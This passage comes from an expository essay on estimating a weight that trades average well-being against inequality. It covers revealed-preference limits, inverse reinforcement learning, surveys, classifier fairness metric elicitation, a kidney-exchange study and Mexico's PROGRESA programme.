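Choices between income distributions can therefore reveal the product (1 − γ)(1 − ε) but neither of its factors. If the product is 0.25, γ and ε could both be 0.5, or γ could be 0.75 and ε could be 0. In the second case, the person would have no special concern for the worse off but would think that money matters much more to the poor.

On either reading, incomes of 16,000 and 81,000 for two people are as good as about 39,000 each, which is well below the mean of 48,500. The two readings also agree about every other distribution of income, but they disagree about the three policies, whose outcomes are already in units of well-being. Someone with ε = 0.5 chooses B, while someone with ε = 0 chooses A.

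Björkegren and colleagues mention the same difficulty in a footnote. If an analyst wrongly assumes that well-being rises in a straight line with income, the estimated welfare weights can partly reflect how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. Their method treats the relationship between outcomes and well-being as known.

To separate γ from ε, we need evidence about γ alone. One possible source is how people gamble with their own money, since no one else's share is involved. Skalse and colleagues explain that if someone maximises expected utility, their choices between lotteries determine their utility function except for its zero point and unit. We could ask people what certain income they would consider as good as a coin toss between 16,000 and 81,000. An answer of 42,250 implies γ = 0.5, and with a product of 0.25 this gives ε = 0.5. An answer of about 39,000 implies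 γ = 0.75, and the same product gives ε = 0.

The answers have to be very accurate, though. A difference of about 3,000 in the answer separates an ε that selects B from one that selects A, and an answer of about 38,400 would give ε = −0.25, which is a preference for inequality in well-being. The method also assumes that people avoid gambles only because money matters less to them when they have more of it. If someone hates uncertainty for its own sake, their γ will seem higher than it is, and we will underestimate their ε.

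### When people choose inconsistently

People don't always give the same answer to the same question. The usual way to allow for this is a logit model, in which people choose the better option more reliably the further ahead it is. Let b be the effect of the mean on their choices and f the effect of the gap. Each step from A to B to C lowers the mean by 0.5, and the steps close the gap by 5 and then 3. So

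log-odds of choosing B over A = −0.5b + 5f

log-odds of choosing C over B = −0.5b + 3f

Suppose people choose B over A 73 per cent of the time and C over B 20 per cent of the time. The log-odds of these choices are about 1 and −1.4. Solving the equations gives f = 1.2 and b = 10, so λ = f/b = 0.12.

Inconsistent choices give an exact number where consistent ones gave only a range, because the frequency of mistakes shows how close two options are. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in this model, noisy comparisons generally reveal more about an objective than noiseless ones. They add that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If people find the choice between A and B harder to think about, and so choose twice as noisily there, the same percentages imply λ = 0.131. If they are twice as noisy about B and C, λ is 0.112. Without any assumption about how the two levels of noise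 compare, we know only that most people choose B over A and most choose B over C, which gives the old range of 0.1 to 0.167.

The sizes of b and f are hard to interpret on their own. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that rescaling an objective can look the same as changing the amount of noise. If b and f both double, people may care twice as much about everything, or they may be choosing more carefully. The ratio λ stays the same in either case, but someone who compares only f between two groups could mistake more careful choices for greater concern about fairness.

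We lose even the ratio if benefit and unfairness always move together. Imagine that every past decision offered to close the gap at a cost of 0.1 in mean well-being per unit. The log-odds of accepting a one-unit reduction are then f − 0.1b. If officials accept 55 per cent of the time, this equals about 0.2, and all of these fit:

| b | f | λ | Policy it selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.12 | B |
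| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | C |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | C |

A million such decisions would show only that λ is above 0.1. Björkegren and colleagues find the same problem in welfare programmes. If a programme's effects on two outcomes always rise and fall together across households, we can't infer from its priorities how much weight each outcome was given.

We can address this by observing choices where closing the gap lowers the mean by different amounts. We also need enough options. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) notes that when an objective is a weighted sum of features, an observer can't recover it exactly unless there are more options than features. Three policies are the minimum for two features, the mean and the gap. If the officials also cared about administrative cost, we would need at least four.

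### Pooling people who disagree

So far everyone has had the same λ. Now suppose some people have a λ of 0.05 and the others 0.25, and they all choose as noisily as in the last example, with b = 10. An analyst fits one logit model to everyone's anonymous choices between A and B and between B and C.

| Share with λ = 0.05 | Share with λ = 0.25 | Average λ | Fitted λ | Policy the fitted λ selects |
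|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.073 | A |
| 50% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.133 | B |
| 40% | 60% | 0.17 | 0.50 | C |

The fitted values don't match any person in the population. When 60 per cent of people have the higher λ, the fitted λ gives weight only to the worse-off group, though nobody holds a view close to that. The model also fits disagreement between people as random error in their choices, so the fitted b is between 0.3 and 1.6 instead of 10, as if everyone had chosen almost at random.

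The methods that train language models have the same problem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves the result, mentioned earlier, that the standard fit combines people's answers like a Borda count. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this tends to favour compromise responses that no group strongly objects to over responses that divide people. A moderate λ estimated from pooled ratings may therefore reflect how the ratings were pooled rather than anyone's moderate views. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that no fitting method can learn a population's average reward from anonymous preferences. If half the population prefers B to A, we can't tell whether the B supporters care a great deal and the A supporters hardly at all, or the reverse.

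An even split may not reflect disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations that produce the same 50–50 result. In one, half the people always prefer one option and half always prefer the other. In another, everybody wavers between the two. In the third, nobody has a preference, but the form requires an answer, so everybody picks at random. A developer should treat these populations very differently, but anonymous forced choices can't tell them apart.

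Asking people the same question twice reveals how much of their disagreement lasts. In the population with two camps, two people disagree half the time, but nobody contradicts their own answer. In the other two populations, people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the lasting part of the disagreement is measured by the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person contradicts their own answer. Letting people abstain then separates those who waver from those with no preference.

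In their simulations, a rule that used only anonymous choices did little better than chance at telling apart three similar cases, while one that used both repeats and abstentions did so reliably. The simulated data followed the theory's assumptions, so the result is more a check on the mathematics than evidence about real people. One assumption is that a given person's second answer is independent of the first. People who remember their first answer will repeat it to look consistent, which will make them seem more certain than they are.

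*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* similarly describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that developers need three-way or richer answers when groups differ in ways the data don't record. If we ask each person enough varied questions, we can estimate a separate λ for each and learn that some people are at 0.05 and others at 0.25. But a system that serves all of them still needs one policy, and we can't learn from their choices how much each person's λ should count.

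### What behaviour can reveal in general

These problems are cases of a general limit that both economists and computer scientists have studied. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers a person's objective, or reward function, from what they do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of this field and its counterpart in economics, explains the limit by counting. Choice frequencies reveal only differences between the values of actions. With three actions in a given situation, they fix two differences, which are not enough to determine three rewards.

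The missing number matters only when choices have later consequences. Suppose an official chooses A over C. If only this year's results count, the official's λ is below 0.125. But perhaps the official expects A to raise next year's mean by 1 without widening that year's gap, and values next year as much as this one. Then A scores 7 − 8λ against C's 5, so the choice fits any λ below 0.25, twice the earlier limit.

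An objective can even contain what looks like a fairness term that has no effect on behaviour. Suppose an official cares only about mean well-being. Each year, we subtract a penalty from the official's objective for the gap that the year's decision leaves for the next year, then add the same amount back a year later. If the official discounts the future, we make the penalty smaller to match. Each amount added back cancels the penalty before it, so the total changes only by an amount fixed at the start, and the official behaves exactly as before. Computer scientists call such additions potential shaping.

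*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no method can detect them from behaviour alone, because the data would be identical with and without them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this limit holds for very general sets of situations and actions.

How much ambiguity remains depends on the type of data. Skalse and colleagues compare several:

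| Data, in unlimited amounts | What stays unknown, among other things |
|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal behaviour | Any change that leaves the best actions the same |
| Behaviour with logit-type noise | Potential shaping |
| Noiseless comparisons of outcomes over time | At least the unit, and in some environments everything but the ranking |
| Choices between lotteries over such outcomes | The unit, and some potential shaping |

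Perfectly optimal behaviour is among the least informative, much as a person who always picks B tells us less than one who sometimes slips.

Inverse reinforcement learning can still be very useful. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent. A recommender that works on the same roads doesn't need a model of why drivers like a route. Using the learned objective somewhere new is dangerous because actions have different consequences there. The added penalties and rewards in a shaped objective may no longer cancel, and a system could start to close or widen gaps for no good reason. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward can depend on what an action leads to, the learned reward may be practically anything wherever those consequences have changed.

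One solution is to observe people in a second environment. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different consequences identify the rewards up to a constant. Another is to assume the reward of one action in every situation, for instance that doing nothing is worth zero. Rawat and Rust consider this assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong value can fit the observed behaviour perfectly but mispredict what people do when circumstances change.

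### Mistakes that behaviour cannot reveal

All these methods assume that we know how people get from what they want to what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They treat a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

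Someone who picks B may have a λ of 0.13 and choose well. They may also pick B out of a habit of choosing the middle option, with a λ of 0 (which favors A) or 0.3. They could even think B is the worst of the three and always choose what they like least. Observing them in more environments may not help, because they may use the same planner in all of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that their proof is easy. Their main argument is that the obvious remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't work. The simplest pairs include absurd ones, such as a person who wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or a person whose only goal is to do whatever they do. A realistic account of human biases takes longer to write down than either. And for any realistic account, there is another of about the same length in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans against those wants.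 These claims are partly informal, because the length of a description depends on the language we write it in.

I think we can still believe that people want roughly what they seem to want, but our confidence comes from something other than their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this other source a normative assumption, and note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. If the person who chose B later says they misread the table and wanted C, most of us would believe them, on the assumption that a considered statement counts for more than a hasty choice.

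A more accurate model of how people choose also helps. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. So an analyst who allows for people's habit of picking the middle option will usually get closer to the truth than one who doesn't.

### Which remedies to use

| Problem | What solves it | What we still have to assume |
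|---|---|---|
| One choice gives a range | Choices at new exchange rates | We know which options were available |
| Gaps or the worst off | Choices that affect three or more people | People apply the same view to larger groups |
| Income hides ε | A separate estimate of γ | Attitudes to risk show what money is worth to people |
| Benefit and unfairness move together | Options where they move separately | Noise is similar from one question to the next |
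| People have different weights | Several questions per person, with repeats and an option to abstain | Earlier answers don't influence later ones |
| Choices have later consequences | A second environment, or a known reward for one action | We know what people expected to happen |
| People make unknown mistakes | A view about which choices are mistakes | That view is right |

A survey can use most of these remedies because its designers choose the questions. A study of past decisions depends on the options having varied in a useful way. Neither method can remove the last problem by collecting more choices, or use choices to determine how to combine the weights of people who disagree.

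But we may not need to solve every problem. Rawat and Rust point to proofs that some predictions about new circumstances hold even when the data don't determine the reward function. Similarly, we can choose B from the three policies even if the data only narrow λ to between 0.11 and 0.15.

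## Estimating the weight by asking people

To estimate the weight with a survey, we first choose who will answer and from what standpoint. We then offer respondents choices between higher average well-being and a smaller gap, and adjust the options until each respondent finds two of them equally good. Finally, we fit a formula to the answers and report how much people differ. All of these steps can change the estimate, and the standpoint can change it a great deal.

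### Turning an answer into a number

Suppose someone finds policies A and C equally good. They would give up 1 point of mean well-being to remove a gap of 8, so their λ is 1/8, or 0.125.

Few people will be exactly indifferent between the first two policies we show them, so we adjust one. We can ask a respondent to choose between A and a policy that gives everyone the same amount, starting that amount at 6 and lowering it until they switch to A. If they switch at an amount e, their λ is (6 − e)/8. Someone who switches at 5 has a λ of 0.125 again. The objective selects B at the λ of anyone who switches between 5.2 and 4.67, and C at the λ of anyone who still prefers equality at 4.6.

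A leaky-bucket question estimates ε instead. The respondent imagines taking a little well-being from a person at 10 and carrying it to a person at 2 in a leaky bucket, then says how much could leak before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. Under the power mean, a small gain to the worse-off person counts (10/2)^ε times as much as the same gain to the better-off person. At ε = 1 it counts five times as much, so the respondent accepts the transfer if at least a fifth arrives, which is a loss of up to 80 per cent. At ε = 0.5 it counts about 2.24 times as much, so the respondent accepts a loss of up to about 55 per cent.

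The acceptable loss depends on how far apart the two people are:

| Respondent's view | 10 and 2 | 7 and 4 | 75 and 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 55% | 24% | 11% |
| ε = 1 | 80% | 43% | 20% |
| ε = 2 | 96% | 67% | 36% |
| ε = 10 | almost 100% | 99.6% | 89% |
| λ = 0.125 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A respondent who uses the gap formula accepts the same loss whatever the two people's levels are, while one who uses the power mean accepts a larger loss when one person is much worse off. Asking the question at two pairs of levels therefore helps show which formula fits a respondent, and we should know that before we estimate the formula's parameter.

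The transfer also has to be small. Moving from A to C is a leaky-bucket transfer in which the first group gives up 5 and the second receives 3, a loss of 40 per cent. Under the power mean, someone indifferent between A and C has an ε of about 0.65, which selects B. Treating the move as a small transfer gives an ε of 0.32 instead, which selects A. That calculation leaves out that each unit matters less to the second group as it catches up.

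The row for ε = 10 uses the survey estimate of the English public's aversion to health inequality mentioned earlier. If one group can expect 75 healthy years and another 60, someone with this ε would accept losing 89 per cent of a small transfer of health from the first group to the second. That is a strong view, but people could plausibly hold it. Under policy A, the same ε would make a small gain for the second group worth almost ten million times as much as one for the first, and I doubt anyone thinks this. An estimate of ε is only trustworthy at levels similar to those the respondents considered.

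### Whose standpoint

Respondents can answer as affected parties who know which group they belong to, or as impartial observers who divide benefits among other people. They can also answer from behind a veil of ignorance, a device associated with the philosopher John Rawls, meaning they will belong to one of the groups but don't know which.

Affected parties are the people with the best claim to a say, and also the people whose answers are hardest to interpret. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, ran 29 games in which 467 participants made choices that affected their own payoff and other people's. They modelled a participant's satisfaction as

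w × the other person's payoff + (1 − w) × the participant's own payoff

and let w depend on who was ahead. Ignoring how people react to bad behaviour by others, they estimated w at about 0.42 for participants who were ahead and about 0 for those who were behind.

An impartial person applying mean − λ × gap would give the other person's payoff a weight of 0.5 + λ when ahead and 0.5 − λ when behind. A w of 0.42 when ahead would then mean a λ of −0.08, a slight preference for inequality, while a w of 0 when behind would mean a λ of 0.5, a concern only for the worse off. The obvious explanation is that people give themselves extra weight in both positions. If that extra weight is the same in both, subtracting the w when behind from the w when ahead cancels it. The remaining 0.42 is 2λ, so λ is 0.21, which selects C.

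I wouldn't rely on that figure. Nobody knows whether self-interest is equally strong in both positions, and the payoffs were money, not well-being. Charness and Rabin also warn that their choice of games influences the estimates. But the calculation shows how badly wrong our estimate could be if we asked only people who are ahead, or only people who are behind.

Some of the choices cost the participant nothing, which brings them closer to the impartial standpoint. Charness and Rabin attribute about 70 per cent of such choices to a wish to raise everyone's payoffs, especially the lowest, about 20 per cent to a dislike of unequal payoffs, and 10 per cent to a wish to come out ahead. They also cite an experiment by Charness and Grosskopf in which 108 people each received 600 and could set another person's payoff anywhere from 300 to 1,200. In that experiment, 74 per cent chose 1,200, twice their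 own payoff.

Even when their own payoff was at stake, many participants put the total ahead of equality. About half chose 375 for themselves and 750 for the other person over 400 each. None of the 36 people who could replace a split of 800 and 200 with nothing for either person did so. Charness and Rabin conclude that earlier research had exaggerated how much people want to reduce inequality as such, and they mention similar evidence from Engelmann and Strobel. These results support the earlier advice to keep λ at or below 0.5 for two groups.

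### Behind the veil

*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) used the veil in a survey of 300 people in the UK, with quotas for age, sex and party. Participants read about five imaginary lives, from that of a person who loved their job and had a close family to that of a person who was too ill to work and always lonely. The median ratings of these lives were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 on a life satisfaction scale from 0 to 10.

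Each participant then acted as a policymaker, choosing between a policy that gave everybody the same life and one that moved some people down a step and the rest up a step. The participant would be affected too, but didn't know in which direction. The survey began with a 1 in 2 chance of the worse life. If a participant refused the second policy, the chance fell to 1 in 5, then to 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on, down to 1 in a million. In the choices that did not involve death, the median participant refused at 1 in 5 and accepted at 1 in 10.

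Refusing at 1 in 5 means a step down counts at least four times as much as a step up, because four people would gain for each one who lost. Accepting at 1 in 10 means it counts at most nine times as much. Cooper and colleagues take a midpoint of about six. They then combine each participant's answers to all the choices that did not involve death, which gives a median ratio of 4.0. Some aversion to inequality appeared in 87 per cent of participants.

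For two groups of equal size that start at the same level, mean − λ × gap makes one group's loss count (0.5 + λ)/(0.5 − λ) times as much as the other group's gain. A ratio of 4 corresponds to λ = 0.3, which selects C. The conversion is rough because the survey varied how many people would lose, while the example has two groups of fixed size.

A more serious problem with the veil is that a cautious person may choose equality to protect themselves and not care about fairness at all. The survey included personal gambles about the same lives, presented as medical decisions, and the median ratio for these was 2.2. If someone with that ratio applied only their own caution behind the veil, we would infer a λ of about 0.19 and choose C based on a moral view they don't hold.

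But 73 per cent of participants were more averse to inequality than to personal risk, so caution about their own lives can't be the whole explanation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people may take more care with others' lives because they are unsure what others would prefer. If so, part of the difference is still caution, but on others' behalf. The two aversions were also strongly correlated, at 0.62. I think a survey that uses the veil should always include personal gambles, as this one did, so that readers can see how much of the answer might reflect aversion to risk.

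Cooper and colleagues applied the answers to the distribution of life satisfaction in the UK, which has a mean of 7.45. They calculated what level of life satisfaction, if everyone had it, would be as good as this distribution. That level is 6.53 using the average of participants' views and 5.69 using the median participant's view. On these figures, people would give up between 0.9 and 1.8 points of average life satisfaction for complete equality.

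This estimate depends on how people think about very small chances. Many people treat a one-in-a-million chance as if it were much larger, and so refuse gambles they would otherwise accept. Cooper and colleagues had four estimates of what people would give up, two from the policy choices and two from the personal gambles, and these ranged from 0.46 to 1.76 points. When they corrected for this effect, based on a typical person in an earlier experiment, the range fell to between 0.30 and 0.74. They caution that nobody has measured the effect for chances below 1 in 100, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

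### Recovering the measures as well as the weight

So far we have assumed that the designer has decided what counts as benefit and unfairness. For a classifier, a system that sorts people into categories such as likely and unlikely to repay a loan, this is often harder than choosing the weight. The designer has to decide whether it is worse to refuse someone who would have repaid or to lend to someone who won't, and which of these errors most needs to be equally common in every group.

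Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, propose a way to answer all of these questions by showing a respondent two classifiers at a time and asking which is better. They assume that the respondent judges a classifier by its cost:

cost = (1 − t) × weighted error rates + t × weighted gaps in error rates between groups

Here t is the trade-off, which runs from 0 to 1. (Hiranandani and colleagues call it λ, but λ as used here equals t/(1 − t).) Suppose there are two equal groups and one kind of error. A respondent is indifferent between a classifier that is wrong 10 per cent of the time for both groups and one that is wrong 12 per cent of the time for one group and 4 per cent for the other. They would accept 2 more percentage points of average error to close an 8-point gap, so their λ is 2/8, or 0.25, and their t is 0.2.

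The respondent doesn't have to know any of these numbers. The method finds them in order:

1. **The weights on errors.** The respondent compares classifiers that treat every group identically. There are no gaps, so the answers depend only on which errors the respondent minds more. If 10 wrongful refusals seem as bad as 20 bad loans, a refusal has twice the weight. The search for this point narrows the range by half after every four answers.

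2. **The weights on gaps.** One group now gets a classifier that makes the same prediction for everybody, such as refusing every loan, while the other group's classifier varies. This fixes one group's error rates at 0 or 100 per cent, so we always know which group has the higher rate and can replace the absolute gap with an ordinary difference. The answers reflect both errors and gaps, but the weights on errors are already known, so we can subtract their effect. With more than two groups, we repeat this for different ways of dividing them.

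3. **The trade-off.** Only t is left. For any guess at t, we can calculate which error rates would suit a person with that t, and show the respondent the results of two different guesses. The further a guess is from the respondent's own t in either direction, the less they like the result, so their answers show which way to move the next guess.

Hiranandani and colleagues prove that this works if the respondent meets three conditions. The respondent must give a fixed weight to each error and each gap, so that a gap of 8 points is exactly twice as bad as a gap of 4. They may give a wrong answer only when two classifiers are almost equally good. They must also care at least a little about both accuracy and fairness. The method performed very well in simulations, but the randomly generated respondents met these conditions.

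Real people may not, because the second step asks them to consider a system that refuses every loan to one group, and many will think that is outrageous however the other group fares. We will then learn little from their answers about how they weigh an ordinary gap of a few points. Hiranandani's thesis, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (2021), relaxes one condition by extending the method to quadratic costs, so that doubling a gap can make it more than twice as bad.

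The number of questions is another obstacle. By the formulas in the original paper, at the precision used in the simulations, the simplest case of two categories and two groups takes about 550 comparisons, and three categories and three groups take about 6,000. Only about 40 of these concern t, so a designer could set the other weights in advance and ask people only about the trade-off. But when Hiranandani and colleagues used standard weights for part of the formula, the result ranked real classifiers less accurately than when they recovered every part from the respondent.

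In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) report what they believe was the first test with real people. Ten participants compared systems for diagnosing cancer, using charts of how many patients out of 100 each system would diagnose correctly and incorrectly. After the search had found a participant's weights, the participant answered 15 more questions to test whether the weights predicted the answers. The weights predicted between 73 and 100 per cent of each participant's answers, and at least 87 per cent for nine of the ten.

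This is promising, but the study didn't compare the method with a simpler one. A rule that always preferred the system that missed fewer cancers might have predicted many of the same answers. The study also had no groups and no fairness term, so it tested only the search for weights on errors.

I find the interviews the most useful part of the study. Every participant knew which error they thought was worse, but nobody could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing two systems was easier. So asking people to state a λ directly is probably a bad idea, even if they understand what it means. The weights also varied widely. One participant counted correctly identifying a cancer 1.8 times as much as correctly clearing a healthy patient, two others counted it 31 times as much, and most counted it about six or seven times as much.

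Another approach is to let people choose the fairness measure and say how much unfairness they would accept. *I think this is fair* (2025) describes 26 people without AI expertise who did this for a credit-rating system. They were able to do it and tended to set strict limits, though the limits differed. Some changed their minds during the process about which characteristics mattered most, and participants wanted to adapt the standard measures to express what they meant. A designer who fixes the measures in advance to ask fewer questions may therefore get a precise λ for something the respondents don't care about.

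### From public judgments to a kidney exchange

Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but incompatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors, and an algorithm decides who swaps with whom. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues built a version of this algorithm that uses weights from the public (*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, 2020).

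The researchers began by asking 100 people which patient characteristics should and should not affect who gets a kidney. The most popular answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health. The researchers used these to create eight patient profiles. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or was healthy apart from their kidneys. Another 289 people then saw all 28 pairs of profiles and chose who should get the kidney in each.

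To turn these choices into weights, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each profile a score p, so that people choose profile i over profile j with probability

p_i / (p_i + p_j)

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. The 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer scored 0.003.

The scores measure how reliably people prefer one patient to another, and may be a poor measure of how strongly they prefer that patient. The second patient's score of 0.236 means only that about 81 per cent of people would choose the first patient, not that the first patient matters about four times as much. If everyone thought the first patient had a very slightly better claim, everyone would choose that patient, and the second patient's score would be close to zero. Freedman and colleagues recognise this limitation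 and tested whether the size of the scores mattered.

In simulations of five years of exchanges, the algorithm first maximized the number of transplants and used the scores only to break ties. The highest-scoring patients were matched nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones. The scores mainly affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types, since most other pairs were matched anyway. The researchers then replaced the scores with numbers in the same order but ranging only from 1 down to 0.993, and the results hardly changed.

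This helps when the scores are used only to break ties, because the order of the profiles is much easier to learn than the exact weights, but it doesn't help estimate λ. Freedman and colleagues never let the scores reduce the number of transplants, because they hadn't asked people whether they would, for example, give up three transplants for older patients to provide two for younger ones. Without questions like that, the answers can't show how much benefit people would give up for a distribution they prefer. The answers also mix motives, since someone who chooses the 30-year-old may be thinking of the years of life gained, of fairness to someone who has had fewer years so far, or of both.

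Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They surveyed online workers, and say that patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff should all take part. But they admit that the right mix isn't obvious. Medical training doesn't seem to make anyone a better judge of whether a patient's small children should count.

### Why estimates differ

These studies don't produce a common figure, and we shouldn't expect them to. Charness and Rabin's participants divided money between themselves and others, while Cooper and colleagues' participants chose among whole lives from behind a veil of ignorance. Even if the same people had taken part in both, the results could have differed.

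One reason is that people care about how an inequality arose. In their review *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2024) describe how merit, luck and concern for equal opportunity affect people's preferences about distribution. If we don't explain why the first group gets 10 under policy A, some respondents will assume its members worked for it and others that they were lucky, so their answers will differ even if their values don't. A survey for an AI system should describe the real cause, such as that one group lives closer to a hospital.

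The subject of the question also matters. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) compares people's preferences in scenarios about insurance, jobs, mortgages and prison. Most trade-offs drew similar answers in all four scenarios, but two that set fairness against privacy did not. In one of these, the privacy risk was that an outsider could work out general facts about a system's training data. Answers about insurance and mortgages were similar to each other, and both differed from answers about jobs and prison, which were also similar to each other. A designer could perhaps reuse a λ from a similar field, but should check it with a small survey first.

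Cooper and colleagues found no significant relationship between people's aversion to inequality and their political views. They suggest that asking about life satisfaction may separate people's views from familiar arguments over money. If so, the result might not hold for a system that allocates loans or benefits.

Comparisons between countries need particular care, because a British survey and an American experiment usually differ in much more than nationality. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, had Americans and Norwegians make distributive choices in identical environments, which is the right design for separating the effect of the country from that of the question. A company that plans to use one system in several countries would need a similar design.

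### Reporting the spread

Some of the variation in a survey comes from people who would answer differently if we asked them again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people to make the same choices between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 30 participants in one study and 82 in another. When a choice was controversial, participants departed from their own usual answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average. In the larger study, participants were almost perfectly consistent on choices where nearly everyone agreed. Choices that people found difficult were less stable.

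In one controversial case, 63 per cent of answers favoured one patient and 37 per cent favoured the other, so two answers from different people would conflict about 47 per cent of the time. Two answers from the same person would conflict only about 20 per cent of the time, based on the stability that Boerstler and colleagues report for that case. Most people therefore had a lasting view, and their disagreement was real. But a survey that asks each question once would overstate how far apart their views are.

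The remaining spread is often more informative than the median. In the survey by Cooper and colleagues, the middle half of participants had ratios between 1.8 and 13.7. By the same rough conversion as before, that is a λ between 0.14 and 0.43. Someone at the bottom of this range would choose B and someone at the top would choose C, while the 13 per cent of participants with no aversion to inequality would choose A. Publishing only the median of 0.3 would hide the support for A and B. It is better to report the share of respondents each policy would satisfy, and to decide separately how to combine their views.

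We should also report who didn't answer. About 5 per cent of Cooper and colleagues' participants were unable to complete either the personal or the policy choices. Participants who left some choices unfinished complained of too little context, discomfort with choices about death, or difficulty deciding for other people. They are easy to leave out of the analysis because they have no λ to include, but some of them may have meant that nobody should make this trade-off for other people. The designer of an AI system that makes it ought to know how many people think so.

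## Inferring the weight from decisions institutions have made

A government's decisions about which families get a grant may be better evidence than survey answers of the trade-offs that people in power accept. Other families go without when the government chooses, whereas a survey respondent gives up nothing by choosing the fairer policy. But we can only work out a weight from such a decision if we know how much each person would have gained.

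Suppose a programme has one place left, which can go to someone in group P or someone in group R. The officials choose P, who gains 2, over R, who would have gained 5. If they were trying to do the most good, by their own view of whose good counts for more, then

P's weight × 2 ≥ R's weight × 5

and P's welfare weight is at least 2.5 times R's. Now suppose P gains 5 and R would have gained 2. The same choice fits any ratio from 0.4 upwards, so the officials might even give P less weight than R, like the clinic in the earlier example.

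If P is the worse-off group, a ratio of 2.5 corresponds to a λ of about 0.21 in the three-policy example, which selects C. A ratio of 0.4 corresponds to a λ of about −0.21, so the second choice excludes only views that hardly anyone holds. Most programmes record who got the place but not what it was worth to them, so the records would look the same in both cases.

### A cash programme in Mexico

Björkegren and colleagues first estimate the gains, then the weights. They apply this method to PROGRESA, an anti-poverty programme the Mexican government started in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about 20 US dollars at the time, if they visited the doctor regularly or kept their children in school. Within poor communities, officials used a poverty score to rank households and decide who was eligible.

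PROGRESA suits the method because the government introduced it to villages in a random order. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 joined in 1998 and the other 186 in 2000, so researchers could measure the programme's effects by comparing the two groups. On average, it raised consumption by about 16 per cent and slightly reduced young children's sick days, but it barely changed school attendance. Consumption rose more in poorer households and in indigenous ones.

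The second step looks for values that would justify the ranking, given these gains. The model scores each household by

weight × (a + b₁ × gain in consumption + b₂ × gain in health + b₃ × gain in schooling)

The weight is the household's welfare weight, which depends on its income and size, whether it is indigenous, and the age and education of its head. The b terms are the values of each outcome, and a is the value of the transfer apart from its effect on those outcomes.

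The model treats the ranking as a series of choices, as if the officials had picked one household over all the others, then a second over all that remained, and so on through 7,767 households. Each pick follows a logit model like the one described earlier. Björkegren and colleagues then find the values that make the actual ranking most likely.

### The exclusion restriction

Indigenous households ranked higher and gained more, so officials may have favoured them or may have sent the money where it did the most good. To separate these explanations, we need households that differ in how much they gain but not in how much officials care about them, which is their welfare weight. We therefore have to assume that some characteristics affect gains but not the welfare weight. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction.

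In PROGRESA, the excluded characteristics describe who lives in a household, such as the number of men aged 55 or over and the number of women aged 20 to 34. They help predict the gains, but officials are unlikely to have thought that a child's well-being mattered more because of them.

Two non-indigenous households might differ only in these details, so that one gains 2 and the other gains 4. If officials rank the two equally, they aren't responding to gains, and the high rank of indigenous households must come from a higher weight. If officials rank the household that gains 4 well ahead, gains matter to them. We can then compare that household with an otherwise similar indigenous household that also gains 4. If officials rank these two equally, they give them the same weight, and if they rank the indigenous household lower, they give it a lower weight.

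The assumption can fail if officials care about need in ways that no survey records and need is related to the excluded characteristics. Björkegren and colleagues describe a policy that favours needy households, where needier households also spend more of a grant on food. An analyst who leaves need out could conclude that the policy gives weight to food consumption and treats all households equally. An analyst who doubts the exclusion restriction can instead fix some of the values in advance, for instance by assuming equal welfare weights, and estimate the rest, but the estimates then depend on those assumptions.

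### What PROGRESA's ranking implies

The table shows how much a household with each characteristic counts compared with an otherwise identical household without it. (The paper gives logarithms, converted here into multiples.)

| Characteristic | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Weight implied by the 1999 ranking | Weight implied by the 2003 ranking | Residents' weight in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
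| Indigenous | 1.83 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Half the income | 1.18 | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| One more member | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
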